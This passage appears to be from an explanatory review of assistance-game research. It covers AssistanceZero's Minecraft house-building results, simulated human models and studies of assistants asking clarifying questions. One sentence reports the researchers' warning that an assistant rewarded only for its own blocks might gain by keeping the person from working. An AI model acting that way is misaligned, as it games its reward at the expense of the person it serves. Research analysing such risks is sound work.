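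Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard algorithm that learns by trial and error. Early in training, most of the blocks that the assistant placed were wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing. Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates predicting from acting. It extends AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go by searching through possible moves. AlphaZero has to know the result of each move, but here the result depends on what the person does next and on a goal the assistant can't see. AssistanceZero therefore trains a neural network to predict both. To plan, it repeats these steps many times:

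1. Choose an action for the assistant to try in the simulation.
2. Draw the person's next action from the network's predictions.
3. Work out how the grid would look, and update the predicted probability of each block type in each position.
4. Calculate the expected reward under those probabilities, then continue from the new position.

Suppose the network predicts a 0.7 probability that a certain position should hold stone. Placing stone there is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average. At a probability of 0.4, it would be worth −0.2, and the assistant would do better to work elsewhere until the person's actions made it clearer what belongs there. Because step 3 updates the predictions, the search can account for what the assistant would learn from the person's next move. Shah's pie example requires this kind of planning.

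The first comparison used a simulated person and 1,000 houses that the assistants had not seen in training:

| Assistant | House completed | Actions by simulated person | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO after further tuning | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

The tuned version of PPO earned reward only for its own blocks. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, because such an assistant may gain by keeping the person from working and doing the work itself. AssistanceZero did equally well in the test without the search, using only what it had learned in training, so its advantage didn't come from extra computing time during the game.

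### Eighteen games by five people

An assistant that trains for so long needs a simulated person to practise with. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people playing 18 games, half alone and half with an experienced player as assistant. They built eight simulated people of three kinds. Two tried to maximize reward, one of them with some randomness that made it approximately Boltzmann-rational. Three imitated the recorded players, and the other three used piKL, a method that combines imitation with planning.

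After five minutes of building alone, real people had completed 42 per cent of the house. The approximately Boltzmann-rational player had completed 96 per cent, the best imitator 17 per cent, and the piKL player trained on all the recordings 44 per cent. Pure imitators fell behind because their small errors accumulated.

The choice of simulated person also affected how much the assistant helped. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a separate assistant with each of the eight simulated people and tested each assistant with all eight. The median number of actions across the eight was 241 without help, 227 with the assistant trained with the approximately Boltzmann-rational player, and 182 with the one trained with the piKL player. Both assistants used the same learning algorithm. The choice rule that much of IRL relies on therefore described poorly how people build houses, and training the assistant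 with it removed most of the possible benefit.

The researchers then compared the piKL-trained AssistanceZero assistant with two that resemble ordinary AI products. One predicted the person's next action and took it when its confidence was high, much as GitHub Copilot completes code. The other started from the same predictor and was then trained to imitate the experienced human assistant (supervised fine-tuning). A simulated person who needed 245 actions when working alone still needed 240 and 241 with these two assistants, but only 179 with the AssistanceZero assistant, which built 26 per cent of the house.

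Sixteen real people then each built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone and with each of three assistants, in varying order and without knowing which assistant they had. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the helpfulness of the fine-tuned assistant at 1.7, AssistanceZero at 3.1 and an expert human at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed by how AssistanceZero responded to corrections. For example, if it had built a wall too high and the person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

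This is good evidence that assistance games can work with real people on a large problem, but the conditions suited the theory. Participants could see a transparent blueprint of the house, so they knew exactly what they wanted and their goal never changed. The fine-tuned assistant had only nine games of expert help to imitate, while AssistanceZero could practise in simulation for as long as necessary. Laidlaw and colleagues also didn't test an assistant trained on people's ratings, because raters would find it hard to say whether a single step to the left was helpful.

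Some researchers have tried to avoid predicting goals by having the machine increase a person's empowerment, meaning how much her actions influence what happens. In *AvE* (2020), experiments that included real users suggested that inferring the goal is better when the list of possible goals is short and correct. When the list was long or wrong, empowerment could make people succeed significantly more often, although those who succeeded took longer. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) extended the approach to Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. The Minecraft results suggest that a long list is manageable if the goals have a structure that the machine can learn, as houses do, but they don't help when the list leaves out what the person wants.

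### Assistants that ask in words

Unlike the Minecraft assistant, which couldn't speak, an assistant built on a language model can ask questions. Laidlaw and colleagues propose training such models through assistance games too, but haven't yet tried it. Each message would count as an action. One language model would play a user whose task is hidden from the assistant, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed it. This would give the assistant a reason to ask for missing details.

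Existing assistants often have a record of what the person did before, which may make a question unnecessary. If the café-goer tells her phone to order coffee for a meeting, her past orders show which café she uses, but only she knows how many people are coming. *iPrefBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a phone, labels each missing detail by whether the agent could find it in the user's history or only by asking. Adding a separate clarification stage made agents ask many more questions. They learned more of what they needed and completed more tasks, but a smaller share of their questions were necessary, so the improvement came partly from shifting work to the user.

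An agent can also keep explicit probabilities, as in the theory of queries described earlier. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), one version gives a language model several complete profiles of what the user may like, each with a probability, and has it propose one question. Another version gives each preference its own probability, so ten yes-or-no preferences need only ten probabilities, even though they allow 1,024 possible profiles. This treats the preferences as independent, so learning that someone is vegan would not lower the probability that she wants cheese on her pasta.

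An assistant can learn from other people's data which questions are worth asking. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) describes an assistant that learned from conversations with simulated people and that real people then tried. It learned which preferences many users care about, such as how much detail they want, but it couldn't fully determine what each user wanted this way, so it still had to adapt to individuals. Participants also preferred responses that left them in control, such as by asking before acting.

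*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) tested a language model trained to clarify what people want against the same model without that training, in conversations with real people. The trained model's results came closer to the reference, and it used 2,698 tokens (pieces of text) per round, compared with 5,563 for the original. It also asked fewer yes-or-no questions, and the answers contained less hedging and speculation. Most of the saving in tokens was in the model's own reasoning, so the assistant needed less computation, but this doesn't show that the conversation took less of the person's time.

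### When asking makes people less careful

A question may also change how a person treats the answer that follows. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this with 180 people making everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip. Half first answered two questions about their preferences, and the assistant based its recommendations on their answers. The other half got recommendations straight away, based on randomly chosen preferences. Everyone saw three recommendations, two of which each broke one of the requirements listed on the screen. For example, a person needed a lock within a week and told the assistant that she would install it herself. The assistant recommended a lock she could install, but it would take two weeks to arrive.

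| | Without questions | With questions |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent reading the recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who had answered questions were more satisfied and felt that the assistant understood them better, but they didn't report more trust in it. They accepted 60 per cent of recommendations with a fault in a part they had been asked about and 43 per cent of those with a fault elsewhere, which is close to the 39 per cent for people who were asked no questions. Being asked about a part seems to have made people less likely to check it, rather than less careful about everything.

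Whether the questions help on balance depends on how often the assistant is wrong. In the experiment, two thirds of the recommendations were faulty by design. If one in ten were faulty and the acceptance percentages stayed the same, people would accept 135 more correct recommendations and 13 more faulty ones out of every 1,000. The questions would then help on balance if a faulty lock is only a nuisance, but not if accepting a fault does more than ten times as much harm as needlessly revising a correct answer. Some of the extra acceptance is justified, because the recommendations fitted people's preferences better. The study didn't compare the total time people spent, because its measures excluded the time they took to answer the questions.

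Assistants now commonly ask clarifying questions, and Zheng and colleagues cite product documentation from OpenAI and Anthropic as examples. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI treats people's instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of what they value. In the terms used here, an instruction is strong evidence about θ but does not define it. An assistant that followed this principle would give the one-week deadline at least as much weight as the answer about installation. It would still have to guess, ask or consult the person's history about anything the instructions left out.

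### More information, or better use of it?

The grid game gives the cleanest comparison. The assistant without memory and the full assistant had the same view of the simulated person, but only the full assistant could combine what it saw over time. This raised the joint score by 0.5 when her moves carried no penalty and by 1.6 when they did. Telling the assistant the answer from the start added another 0.3 and 0.4, respectively. Most of the benefit therefore came from using the available evidence well.

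The Minecraft results support the same conclusion. PPO and AssistanceZero could observe the same actions by the same simulated person, but AssistanceZero built 27 per cent of the house while PPO built at most 7 per cent. With AssistanceZero in both cases, replacing the approximately Boltzmann-rational player with the piKL player raised the number of actions saved from 14 to 59. A good model of the person seems to matter about as much as a good way of planning with it.

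In conversation, the larger obstacle seems to be missing information about people's preferences. In Saracay and colleagues' shopping test, the same language model did far worse when it had to help simulated shoppers discover their preferences than when it was given those preferences at the start. A better model of how people discover what they want might narrow that gap.

The experiments by Woodward and colleagues and by Laidlaw and colleagues show that an assistant can learn and help during the same task. Neither group compared its assistant with one that had an equally good model of the person but had to finish learning before it acted. The results therefore don't isolate the advantage that Shah and colleagues described, or show how much people gain when an assistant combines learning with helping.
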